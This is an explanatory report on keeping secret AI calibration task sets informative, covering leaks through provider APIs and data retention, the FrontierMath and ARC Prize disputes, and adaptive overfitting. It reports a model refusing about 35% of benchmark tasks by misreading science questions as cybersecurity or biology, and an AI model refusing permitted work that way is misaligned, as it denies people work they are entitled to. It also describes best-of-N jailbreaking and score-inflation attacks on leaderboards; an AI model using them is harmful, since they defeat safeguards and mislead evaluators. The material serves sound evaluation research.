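# Keeping AI calibration tasks secret under repeated use

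## What is a secret calibration task set, and what makes it informative?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do. An evaluator gives the model tasks, grades its answers and reports a score, usually the share of tasks it got right. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, and governments use them to judge risks. If a model saw the tasks during training, its score may reflect memory rather than ability, so some evaluators keep their tasks secret. But a secret task is useful only when a model attempts it, and each attempt can reveal information about the task. The prompt may pass through the developer's servers, and the score may influence what the developer builds next.

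### Tasks, task sets and calibration tasks

A *task* is a problem together with a way of grading the answer. It can be a multiple-choice question or a programming job that takes hours. A *task set* is a collection of tasks that yields one overall score, and a published one is usually called a benchmark. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues define a benchmark's content as the prompts, the answer keys, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method for adding up the results. They would keep the content private and publish the design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

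Machine learning researchers have long trained models on one part of their data and kept back the rest, the *held-out set*, for testing. A held-out set need not be secret, since developers can be able to read the tasks and still not train on them. According to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems by the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, statistical theory called for locking test sets away, but researchers posted them publicly on the internet. A *secret task set* is a collection of test tasks that its holders withhold from developers and the public.

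A *calibration task*, or reference task, is a task with known reference results, which evaluators use to check their own measurements, much as a shop checks its scales with a certified kilogram weight. Suppose an institute holds 120 secret tasks and has run one model on them many times, with a setup it has checked closely. The model solves 50% on average. Two other evaluators then run the same model on the same tasks. One counts 61 correct answers (51%) and the other 46 (38%). Because the model and tasks are the same, the evaluator at 38% has very likely set something up wrongly, and its scores for other models are suspect until it finds the fault. The evaluators need the known score because they could both make the same mistake. If both cut the model's answers off too early, they could agree on 38%, and only a comparison with the known 50% would reveal the error.

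Something similar happened in late 2024, when the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a public set of grade-school mathematics problems. Their scores differed by more than 5 points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams shared code and logs and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text, and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. GSM8K had no agreed reference score for this model, so the teams had to work out for themselves which score to trust. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test, they deliberately wrote different prompts and got scores from 73.3 to 82.7. A reference score therefore means little without a record of how it was produced.

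The same network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and now concentrates on the science behind evaluations. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and to investigate substantial discrepancies. Published scores mostly concern public tasks, but calibration tasks should be secret because newer models may have learned the answers to public ones. A model that remembers an answer can often give it even when a faulty setup cuts its reasoning short. The setup then passes the check but understates the same model's ability on tasks it has never met. A later leak makes no difference for a model whose weights no longer change and which cannot browse the web.

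### Two conditions for an informative set

A task set is *informative* if its scores still predict scores on fresh tasks and still distinguish the systems being compared. *Fresh tasks* are unused tasks from the same population as the secret set.

Prediction matters because hardly anyone cares about 120 particular problems. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the tasks in the set, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider universe of similar tasks. A model can have plenty of the one and little of the other. Truong and colleagues recall an early check on GPT-4, which solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none out of ten recent ones. The *score gap*, the score on the reused set minus the score on fresh tasks, was about as large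 as it can get. (The recent problems may have been somewhat harder, but difficulty alone is a poor explanation for ten against zero.)

The condition is narrow because the fresh tasks come from the same population. NIST also runs a testing programme on unpublished data, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), and NIST's *FAQs* for it warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. Hardt's essay says that rankings of models carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, but their accuracies do not. Stable rankings are reassuring for leaderboards but help less with calibration, where evaluators compare the scores themselves.

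A task set may predict performance on fresh tasks perfectly well and still fail to separate models, as when every model scores 99%. *A benchmark is a sensor* compares a test to an instrument with a limited range. All the tasks are too hard for models below the range and too easy for models above it, and in both cases different models get nearly the same score. The essay uses a toy model to estimate this effect for the private part of FrontierMath's hardest tier, a set of difficult mathematics problems. It converts scores into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places many benchmarks on one scale. A score of 50% fixes a model's position to within about 0.75 index points, whereas at 95% the uncertainty is about 4. The essay cautions against relying heavily on the exact curves, but their general shape is what one would expect.

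### How precise is a score?

Even a perfectly kept secret set gives an uncertain score, because its tasks are only a sample of those the evaluator might have written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats test questions in this way, as a draw from a larger population that nobody sees. Say a model would solve a share $p$ of that population, and the set contains $n$ tasks drawn independently. The standard error of the score, roughly its typical distance from $p$, is then

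$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 120 tasks and a score of 50%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/120} \approx 0.046$, or 4.6 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so that score is compatible with a true value between 41% and 59%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

The formula understates uncertainty for small sets. In simulations with 100 tasks, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The problem is most obvious at extreme scores. A model that solves all 120 tasks, for example, gets a standard error of zero. Bowyer et al. recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives a range of about 97% to 100% in that case. For scores near 50% on 120 tasks, the two methods give almost the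 same range.

A standard error of 4.6 points is too large for comparing the two evaluators in the calibration example, because they ran the same tasks. The luck of which tasks got into the set affects both equally, so the only chance variation left is the model's inconsistency from run to run. Suppose the model solves half of the tasks nine times in ten and the other half one time in ten. It still averages 50%, but the standard error of a single run on these tasks is $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/120}$, about 2.7 points. The evaluator at 38% was 12 points off, more than four times that.

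Repeating the runs widens the difference between the two kinds of error. With ten runs per task, the error for the same 120 tasks falls to 0.9 points, while the error for fresh tasks only falls from 4.6 to 3.8, because repetition adds no new tasks. An evaluator who treats the 1,200 answers as 1,200 independent tasks would get 1.4 points, which is too large for the same tasks and too small for fresh ones. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) cites the same pattern in real code tests, where the pooled range was about twice as wide as it should have been for the same problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. So calibration can be quite exact with a modest number of tasks, even when those tasks give only a rough idea of a model's general ability.

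### Three ways of losing value

A task set loses its value when its content leaks, when its scores guide development, or when models outgrow it.

A leak begins with an *exposure*, any event in which a task's content reaches a person or system outside the group that holds it. An exposure does damage if the content then gets into a model's training data, or if a model with web access finds it during the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) counts both as contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a severe case involving a public test. The researchers gave Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a problem from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, and let it keep writing after its answer. It produced the next problems in the set, with their reference solutions and a typo from the original. Across many such runs it reproduced 96% of HumanEval.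 When the researchers gave no credit for any leaked example on 20 benchmarks, the model's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of four models. That correction is harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those problems unaided. These results also come from public sets, so they don't show how often secret ones leak.

Returning scores to a developer can make a task set less informative even if its contents stay secret. Suppose a developer trains ten equally able versions of a model, an evaluator returns only their scores, and the developer releases the version with the highest score. That version came first by luck, so its score overstates how well it would do on fresh tasks, even though nobody at the company has read a prompt. This is *adaptive overfitting*, in which choosing models based on earlier scores produces gains on a reused test that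 do not carry over to fresh tasks. How fast it builds up depends on how many scores the developer sees and how it uses them.

Developers who know what kind of tasks a test contains can train on similar ones, adjust to the answer format or guess what the grader rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from leaks, in which the test examples themselves enter training. In one of its experiments, the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% of 89 coding tasks, but 68.0% after changes to their requirements or starting code. Part of that drop may be because the altered tasks were harder. Leaks are also difficult to rule out in practice, because the same model sometimes listed grading rules that appeared only in another benchmark's hidden tests.

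Models outgrow a set when they become too good for it, even if nobody cheats. This is called *saturation*, and it means that the test no longer separates the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the top models tie at a low score, the paper calls it stagnation, and the test may become useful again when better models arrive. The paper also notes that saturation can be good news, since for a valid test it means that models can now do the task. A saturated set still has some use for calibration. GSM8K was probably saturated by the time of the three institutes' exercise, but it still exposed Singapore's faulty setup. It would be much less likely to expose a fault that affects only hard problems.

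Secrecy protects mainly against leaks. It makes deliberate training on similar tasks harder, does little about selection by score, and cannot stop models from improving.

### Who sees the tasks

How much each use reveals depends on where the model runs and who runs it. Most evaluators reach commercial models through an API, an interface for sending prompts to a model on someone else's servers, usually the developer's but sometimes a cloud company's.

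| How the model is tested | Who sees the prompts | Who sees the model's answers | Who sees the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through an API | The evaluator; the provider's servers receive every prompt in full | The evaluator; the provider's servers produce every answer | The evaluator, and the developer if the evaluator shares or publishes them |
| On the evaluator's own machines | The evaluator only | The evaluator only | The evaluator, and the developer if the evaluator shares or publishes them |
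| By a third party | The third party and the tasks' owner; also the provider if the third party uses an API | The third party, and whoever it shares them with; also the provider if the third party uses an API | The third party, and whoever it reports to |

The answer key can stay with the evaluator in all three arrangements, unless a model on outside servers does the grading. NIST's AITE programme tests models on the evaluator's own machines. Developers submit their models, and NIST (2026) runs them on sequestered data and publishes the scores on a leaderboard. This keeps the prompts from reaching developers, but the scores still reach them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests a third-party arrangement in which AI companies give their internal tests to outside organisations, which would run them and share the results while keeping the tests private. A rival's servers would still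 receive the tasks if the outside organisation called the rival's model through an API instead of running it on its own machines.

School and university exams face the same problem, and Truong and colleagues use the SAT, the American college admission test, as their model for handling it. The College Board, which runs the SAT, keeps active questions confidential, forbids candidates to disclose them and has supervisors in the room. Candidates see the questions, but they have limited memories and are unlikely to reproduce or spread much of the paper afterwards. A model behind an API must receive the full text of the task at every call, so ten runs of a 120-task set mean at least 1,200 transmissions. The provider can log that text and keep a perfect copy, which can end up in the training data of later models, by intention or by accident. A data-retention agreement can oblige the provider not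 to keep a copy, but the task still has to reach the provider's servers.

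## How do secret tasks leak when a model is tested through an API?

Every test through an API exposes the tasks to the model's provider. The damage depends on what the provider stores, who can read it and whether any of it ends up in training data. An evaluator can usually find out what a provider has agreed to store, but can almost never check what went into training.

### From the evaluator's machine to the provider's servers

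The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation tests most leading models on its ARC-AGI puzzles, and its *Official Testing Policy* describes the procedure in enough detail to trace a single task through it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the first two versions, a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a hidden rule, which the test taker must apply to a new grid. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, has 120 tasks in a *semi-private set*, meaning that they are unpublished but have been sent to outside model providers during testing. Another 120 tasks form a private set, which the foundation keeps for a competition and shows to only a few trusted parties.

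On the evaluator's machine, the file for one task holds the demonstration pairs, the new grid and the correct output. The testing program sends the provider the pairs and the new grid as lists of whole numbers, along with the model's name and settings. Encryption protects the message on its way, but the provider has to decrypt it before the model can process it. When the model's answer comes back, the program compares it with the correct output, which never leaves the evaluator's machine.

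Even if the tester never shares the answer key, both the prompt and the model's answer pass through the provider's servers, and a strong model's answers are mostly right. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model from November 2026, scored 93.8% on ARC-AGI-2. A full log of that run would contain correct solutions to roughly 113 of the 120 tasks, though the other seven would not be marked as wrong. Anyone with logs of several runs could compare the answers and guess which were wrong. Withholding the key therefore protects a task well only while models still fail it.

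Interactive tasks reveal less in each test run. In ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, each task is a small game whose rules the model must discover by playing. The provider receives the screens the model reaches and the moves it makes, but does not need to be sent the game's code. If the model gets stuck early, the provider never receives the later screens.

When the developer of an open-source model offers no API, ARC Prize uses another public provider. That provider also receives the text of the tasks, so an agreement with the developer is not enough to keep them secret.

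These exposures add up quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 38 entries from 14 developers for models released between June 9 and November 20, 2026, all with ARC-AGI-2 scores. If each entry took only one pass through the semi-private set, the foundation sent out 4,560 copies of its tasks in under six months. That is a low estimate, because some entries cover several models and the foundation often tests a model at more than one reasoning level.

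### What the provider stores, and who can read it

Providers usually keep API prompts and outputs for a limited time, often up to 30 days, to check for abuse. Some customers can get *zero data retention*, an agreement that the provider will not store their prompts and outputs. ARC Prize requires this agreement from every provider it tests, but still acknowledges "the possibility of limited leakage over time". The server must hold the prompt in memory while the model runs, and a copy might survive by accident, for instance in an error report, without the evaluator being able to check.

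Without such an agreement, the provider logs the prompt. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, for example, describes in unusual detail the terms that took effect on June 9, 2026 for its most capable models, the "Mythos-class", which include Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic stores each prompt and output, and automated systems search the text for signs of misuse. By default no employee can read it. If the systems flag a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records the access. Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. The same 30-day period applies to customers who use Amazon's or Google's cloud, but the stored text stays with the cloud company.

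The exceptions matter more for evaluators than for most customers, because a safety institute's secret tasks often concern hacking or dangerous biology, subjects that safety filters look for. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test made of long tasks for AI agents, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. It treated science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The filter that blocks answers may be separate from the system that flags conversations for human review, but if both react to similar content, the most sensitive tasks are also the most likely to be kept on file and read by a person.

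Repeated calibration runs could also look suspicious. Anthropic watches for best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the model's safeguards. An evaluator who runs each of 120 tasks ten times, with small changes in wording to test the setup, produces much the same traffic.

Legal orders can also extend storage. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the duty lasted until September. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention. An agreement to delete a prompt later is therefore weaker protection than an agreement never to store it.

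Deleting the tasks on time after 30 days protects them little if the evaluator keeps sending them again. ARC Prize lists seven Anthropic models released between June 9 and November 9, 2026. If ARC Prize had tested each one on its release date, with 30-day retention every time, Anthropic or its cloud partners would have held a copy of the tasks on 126 of those 153 days.

### From storage to training

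A stored task enters a model only if someone selects the stored text as training data, and the terms for business customers generally rule that out unless the customer agrees. When Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule, it said that it would not train new models on the retained data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. A deliberate breach is unlikely, because it would risk the company's business with banks and hospitals for a few hundred test questions. The company could still train on the questions by accident, and an outsider can't check whether it has trained on them.

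OpenAI trained on API data by default until March 2023, and it could train on conversations from the ChatGPT website even after that. In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 255 papers based on work with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the first year after ChatGPT's release. They recorded which datasets each paper used, how many examples the researchers sent, and whether they sent them through the website or the API. Comparing these records with OpenAI's terms, they concluded that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to the two models.

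That figure measures what OpenAI received on terms that allowed training. Balloccu and colleagues could not see what the company did with the data, and many of the benchmarks were on the internet anyway. The study is best read as a record of how carelessly researchers treated test data in 2023. An evaluator who tests through a business API today, with an agreement on retention, is in a much better position, but tasks can still leak through the chatbot website. A contractor who pastes a secret task into a personal account, perhaps to check the wording, sends it under consumer terms, and the evaluator's agreement does not cover that copy.

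Models' own outputs provide suggestive evidence of leaks at most. When Chollet and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, their program sent grids as bare numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. Yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is the colour code ARC uses to display its puzzles. The researchers infer that ARC data are well represented in what the model learned, which seems right because the model could hardly have guessed the code.

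It does not follow that Google trained on semi-private tasks. ARC has published hundreds of tasks with the same colour code, and those would be enough to teach it. Chollet and colleagues themselves suspect a subtler problem, that the public and private tasks are so alike that training on the public ones helps with both. They say that they cannot tell whether this happened by accident or by intention, or how much it raised the scores. (Later sections take up that kind of overfitting and the tests that can detect a real leak.)

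### Side routes

In an ARC test, the answer key can stay on the evaluator's machine because a short program there can check whether a grid is correct. Proofs, reports and medical advice are harder to mark, so evaluators often ask another language model to do it. The grading prompt usually contains the question, the tested model's answer, and a reference answer or list of marking criteria. If the grader runs behind an outside API, its provider therefore receives both the task and its key. That provider may not be the company whose model is being tested, in which case the evaluator needs a retention agreement with it as well. Running a grader with open weights on the evaluator's own machine avoids this, but it may mark less reliably.

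An agreement with the model's provider can't prevent leaks through web access. An agent that looks something up will often put part of the task into its search query, and the search engine and the sites it visits can record that text. ARC Prize leaves web search off for this reason. In a March 2026 post about BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic described online shops that automatically turn search queries into permanent web pages, including queries for things they don't sell. Agents working on the test had left pieces of their questions on such pages, where later agents could find them.

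Some tasks need web access, or at least a computer that can install software. For these, the evaluator can give the agent a saved copy of the pages it needs or limit it to a short list of sites. Both options reduce the leak but change the task, so a reference score from a run with open web access may no longer apply.

Evaluators also leak tasks by publishing records of their tests. A transcript lets outsiders check a result, but a model that reasons aloud tends to restate the problem. In one transcript that Chollet and colleagues quote, Claude checks "row 9, column 15" of a grid, and a reader could rebuild much of the puzzle from enough such remarks. ARC Prize deals with this by publishing details only for public tasks. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026), for example, gives pass and fail marks for individual tasks in the public sets, but only an overall score for the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2.

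People who write and check tasks see them in full, usually with the answers. Human test subjects see the tasks too. To confirm that humans could solve ARC-AGI-2, the foundation recruited testers from the general public and had between two and ten people attempt each task. These testers are a smaller risk than a server log, because few people can recall a 30-by-30 grid a week later. A written question with a distinctive trick would be much easier to remember.

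Software from outsiders can also leak tasks. Competitors who want a verified score submit a program to ARC Prize, which runs it on semi-private tasks, often on computers rented from another company. Staff first read the code to check that it does not record sensitive information or call unknown APIs. The foundation rarely verifies a program that would send the tasks to an API it does not trust.

### A funder with the answers: OpenAI and FrontierMath

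The best-known dispute over access to secret tasks was about FrontierMath and did not involve server logs. The research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, with problems it had commissioned from mathematicians. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. The same day, Epoch added a statement to its paper that OpenAI had supported the work.

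In January 2025 a LessWrong user drew attention to OpenAI's funding of Epoch's maths problems, which many of the contributing mathematicians had not known about. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had kept Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with its contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and their solutions, and said it had agreed verbally not to use them for training.

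Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he personally believed the o3 score was legitimate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had done its own evaluation. In a fuller account, Epoch then wrote that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch was preparing a holdout set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive the problems but not the solutions. When Epoch later added a harder tier, it withheld 20 of the 48 unpublished problems from OpenAI.

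Epoch confirmed that OpenAI had access to the problems. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on them, and the rise to 25% is poor evidence that it did, since o3 also improved sharply on other tests of mathematics and programming. But a promise not to train on the problems doesn't prevent adaptive overfitting, because a developer with the problems and solutions can score every experimental version of a model on them as often as it likes.

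Withholding the solutions to the holdout problems makes such scoring harder. The developer would have to solve the problems itself or rely on its models' most common answer, which is unreliable on problems that they mostly get wrong. As the models improve, that answer is right more often, so withholding the solutions protects the holdout less. Withholding the problems too would be safer, but then the developer could not run the test in-house, and it would still receive the problems once Epoch ran the test through the developer's API.

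The access that came with the money was a bigger problem than the money itself. ARC Prize also accepts donations and free computing from AI companies, but it publishes its donors' names and gives them no privileged access to unpublished tasks. That seems like the minimum for any organization that holds calibration tasks, because a reference score is much less useful if a developer whose model is being tested could have practised on the tasks beforehand.

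### The 2026 dispute over 30-day retention

ARC Prize's rule on zero data retention conflicted with Anthropic's policy in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9 and, from that day, required 30-day data retention for all Mythos-class models. Eligible customers could keep zero data retention for older models, but not in any workspace with access to Mythos-class models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the unpublished tasks for 30 days. ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

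Anthropic made the rule because some attacks can't be detected from any single request. One prompt from a best-of-N attack may look like an ordinary question with odd spelling, and its purpose is clear only when it is seen alongside hundreds of near-copies. Anthropic also gives state espionage and data extortion as examples, since both can be spread over many harmless-looking steps. A provider that deletes each request after answering it cannot connect the requests. Anthropic considered its new models substantially stronger in abilities that attackers could use, so it had more reason to look for such patterns.

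ARC Prize still had reason to refuse. The foundation tells the public that every provider it tests has agreed to zero retention, and an exception for one of the largest would have made the rule hard to enforce on the others. As a result, a leading model went without an independent score on a widely watched test. But The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* shows that Epoch AI, which also has secret tasks, had run FrontierMath on the same model before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July.

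Pressure from much larger customers probably did more to change the rule than ARC Prize's refusal. Microsoft, for example, restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the retention terms. In August OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes as a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs. A day after OpenAI set out the details, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote that his company was working with more than 100 customers on its own system. Customers would store the data on infrastructure they owned, and Anthropic would supply the automated monitoring. The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data* still predicted that the 30-day rule would survive.

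On September 2, TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* described a new Anthropic system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the relevant records in the customer's own cloud and reports anything suspicious to the customer's staff for review. Anthropic planned to introduce it in stages from the autumn. Until it reached them, eligible customers could have zero data retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. On November 23, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

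The change suggests that Anthropic's monitoring needed prompts to be stored, but not by Anthropic. The new arrangement works well for a bank worried about a rogue employee, but less well if the customer is the attacker, because the customer would be reviewing alerts about itself. That may be one reason Anthropic limits who is eligible. Evaluators benefit a good deal, because the provider keeps no copy of the tasks in its logs and its reviewers don't open the flagged ones. Hiding the prompt from the provider while the model processes it would still require something like a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that its operator cannot read.

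ARC Prize has since tested Fable 5, and its results page lists scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. The page also lists scores for Fable 5.1 and 5.2. These appear to be semi-private results, because the page's ARC-AGI-2 score for Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, matches the one ARC Prize labels as semi-private elsewhere.

The date of the test is less clear, because ARC Prize lists the model under its release date of June 9. At least some testing may have happened before September. In late July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cited ARC Prize for a score of around 20% for "Fable-class" models on ARC-AGI-3, though the results page has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5. That figure could have come from the public games, which ARC Prize can run without exposing secret tasks. The semi-private runs more likely took place in September or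 later, when eligible customers could get zero retention for Fable 5 and ARC Prize could test it without breaking its own rule.

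## How can developers overfit to tasks they have never seen?

A zero-retention agreement keeps the tasks out of a provider's logs, but the developer usually still learns the score. That score depends partly on which tasks are in the set, so a developer who acts on it carries a little information about those tasks into the next model. The effect of one score is very small, but acting on twenty can inflate a result by several points without anyone meaning to cheat. Someone who deliberately exploits a few hundred scores can work out most of the answers to a short yes/no test.

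### The luckiest of twenty models

Suppose the developer who picks the highest-scoring of several equally able versions has twenty, each of which would solve exactly half of all the tasks the evaluator might have written. The developer tests all twenty on 120 secret tasks and announces the best score.

With a standard error of about 4.6 points, one version may get 53% and another 44%. These chance errors roughly follow a normal curve. A single draw from a normal curve is as likely to be too low as too high, but the largest of twenty independent draws lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the middle. The winner's expected excess is therefore

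$$1.87 \times 4.56 \approx 8.5 \text{ percentage points}$$

On average, the developer announces 58.5% for a model that would get 50% on fresh tasks. This is *selection bias*, and here it accounts for the whole 8.5-point gap. Testing on fresh tasks would remove it, but repeating the test on the same 120 tasks would not.

The excess grows slowly with the number of versions, from 2.6 points for two versions to about 11 for a hundred and about 15 for a thousand. Adding tasks reduces the excess, but quadrupling the set to 480 only halves it.

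The example is pessimistic in two ways. If one version is much better than the others, it will probably win on merit, and luck will add less to its score. Versions of the same model also tend to fail on the same tasks, so their scores rise and fall together. If any two versions are both right or both wrong on 85% of the tasks, the expected excess falls from 8.5 points to 4.7.

### Turning scores into answers

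Picking the highest score ignores the other nineteen. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that combines many scores and gains much more from them. A slightly stronger version works as follows on a secret test of 1,000 yes/no tasks.

The attacker knows nothing about the tasks and writes 100 small programs. Each program answers any text with an arbitrary yes or no, and always gives the same answer to the same text. Its answers to the 1,000 tasks are effectively random, so it looks to the evaluator like a very bad model.

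The evaluator scores the sheets. A random sheet gets about 500 answers right, with a standard deviation of about 16, so one might get 512 and another 489. The attacker then inverts every sheet that scored below half. A sheet with 489 right answers has 511 wrong ones, so swapping yes and no throughout gives it 511 right answers. Every sheet now has at least 500 right answers, and the average is about 512.6, or 51.3%.

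Finally, the attacker builds a program that runs all 100, flips the answers of those that did badly, and gives the majority's answer. On any one task, each sheet has a 51.3% chance of being right, so the expected number of correct votes is 51.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is right about 60% of the time, because the vote adds up advantages too small to notice in any single sheet.

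The combined program gets 50% on fresh tasks. The attacker chose which sheets to invert based on how they happened to score on the secret tasks, which doesn't predict how they will score on new ones. The program therefore scores 10 points higher on the secret tasks than on fresh ones, even though it has no ability.

This version inverts the poor sheets, but Blum and Hardt discard them, which leaves about 50 votes and a score of about 57%. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses inversion in an example from ordinary statistics. An analyst has measurements of many attributes, all of them pure noise, flips the sign of those with a negative average and adds everything up. The result looks like a strong pattern, but the pattern doesn't exist in the wider population.

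How large the gap gets depends on the number of sheets, $k$, and the number of tasks, $n$. After inversion, each sheet's advantage over guessing is about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$. A majority vote of $k$ sheets multiplies a small advantage by about $0.8\sqrt{k}$. The gap is therefore

$$\text{gap} \approx 0.32\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

as long as it is small. Four times as many sheets double it, and four times as many tasks halve it. The small sets that evaluators often use are in a bad position here. On 120 yes/no tasks, 100 sheets would take the attacker to about 77% and 1,000 sheets to about 99%, whereas picking the best of 1,000 random sheets would give only about 65%.

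Rounding the scores offers little protection. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works when each reported score is off by as much as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 3 points for 1,000 tasks. They also simulated a contest with 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the public ranking. As the number of submissions grew, the attacker's score on those 4,000 rose well above 50%, the level expected by chance, while the score on the other 8,000 stayed close to it.

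*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) describes a related attack that was tried on a real contest. A contestant on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, could infer the answer key from reported scores. The paper recommends that organisers judge contestants only on examples for which no score has been reported.

### Attacks on open-ended tasks

Random guesses are useless if the answer is a number or a working program, because hardly any guess is right. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that if each question has $m$ possible answers and an attacker has no prior knowledge of which is right, the attacker needs at least about $m$ times as many scores to reach the same gap as on a yes/no test.

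They then attacked ImageNet, a collection of photographs that models must sort into 1,000 categories, using its standard test of 50,000 images. They gave the attacker a good model to start from and improved the attack in stages. Using the model's predictions as a first guess helped only a little, and focusing on the images where the model was least confident helped somewhat more. The best attack considered only the two categories the model rated most likely for each image, which made the problem a choice between two answers again. It gained about 3 points from 5,000 scores. By the formula above, the simple voting attack would gain about 10 points from 5,000 scores on 50,000 yes/no tasks.

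The same idea works for language models. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked language model tests using random routers, which are programs that pass each prompt to one of two existing models. Choosing between two models is again a yes/no choice, however complicated their answers are.

Suppose that two models each solve 60 of 120 tasks. They both solve 40, each solves 20 that the other fails, and neither solves the remaining 40. A random router solves about 60. An attacker who gets scores for 100 random routers, inverts the poor ones and takes a majority vote can pick the right model on about 36 of the 40 contested tasks. The combined router then solves about 76 tasks, or 63%, although it would still solve only 50% of fresh ones. (This assumes that both models answer consistently. Otherwise the attacker needs more scores.)

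A well-meaning developer is unlikely to do this by accident, as Feldman and colleagues point out about their own more elaborate attacks. But ordinary development can resemble the voting attack. A team might try fifty small changes to its training data or system prompt, then combine all those that raised the score on the secret set into one model. If most of the changes made no real difference, the team has accumulated chance gains in much the same way as the attacker.

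### How many tasks do repeated scores require?

Statisticians treat each score as the answer to a question: what share of the whole population of tasks would this model solve? The questions are *adaptive* if some are chosen based on the answers to earlier ones. The twenty versions in the first example were not chosen adaptively, because they all existed before the evaluator returned any score. In the voting attack, only the final sheet depended on earlier scores, and the 100 random sheets did not. A single adaptive step is therefore enough to cause serious overfitting.

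If the developer fixes all $k$ models in advance, a standard result bounds the chance that any of their scores is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$:

$$\Pr(\text{any score is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

Suppose the evaluator wants every score to be within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Solving for $n$ gives about 1,340 tasks for 20 models and about 2,720 for 20,000. A thousand times as many models requires only about twice as many tasks, because the number of tasks grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

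That guarantee fails for adaptive questions with raw scores. The gap in the voting attack grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, so the evaluator can hold it constant only by increasing $n$ in proportion to $k$. Dwork and colleagues point out that the cautious alternative, using a fresh batch of tasks for every question, also requires a number of tasks proportional to $k$. In the worst case, then, reusing a set and returning exact scores saves the evaluator very little.

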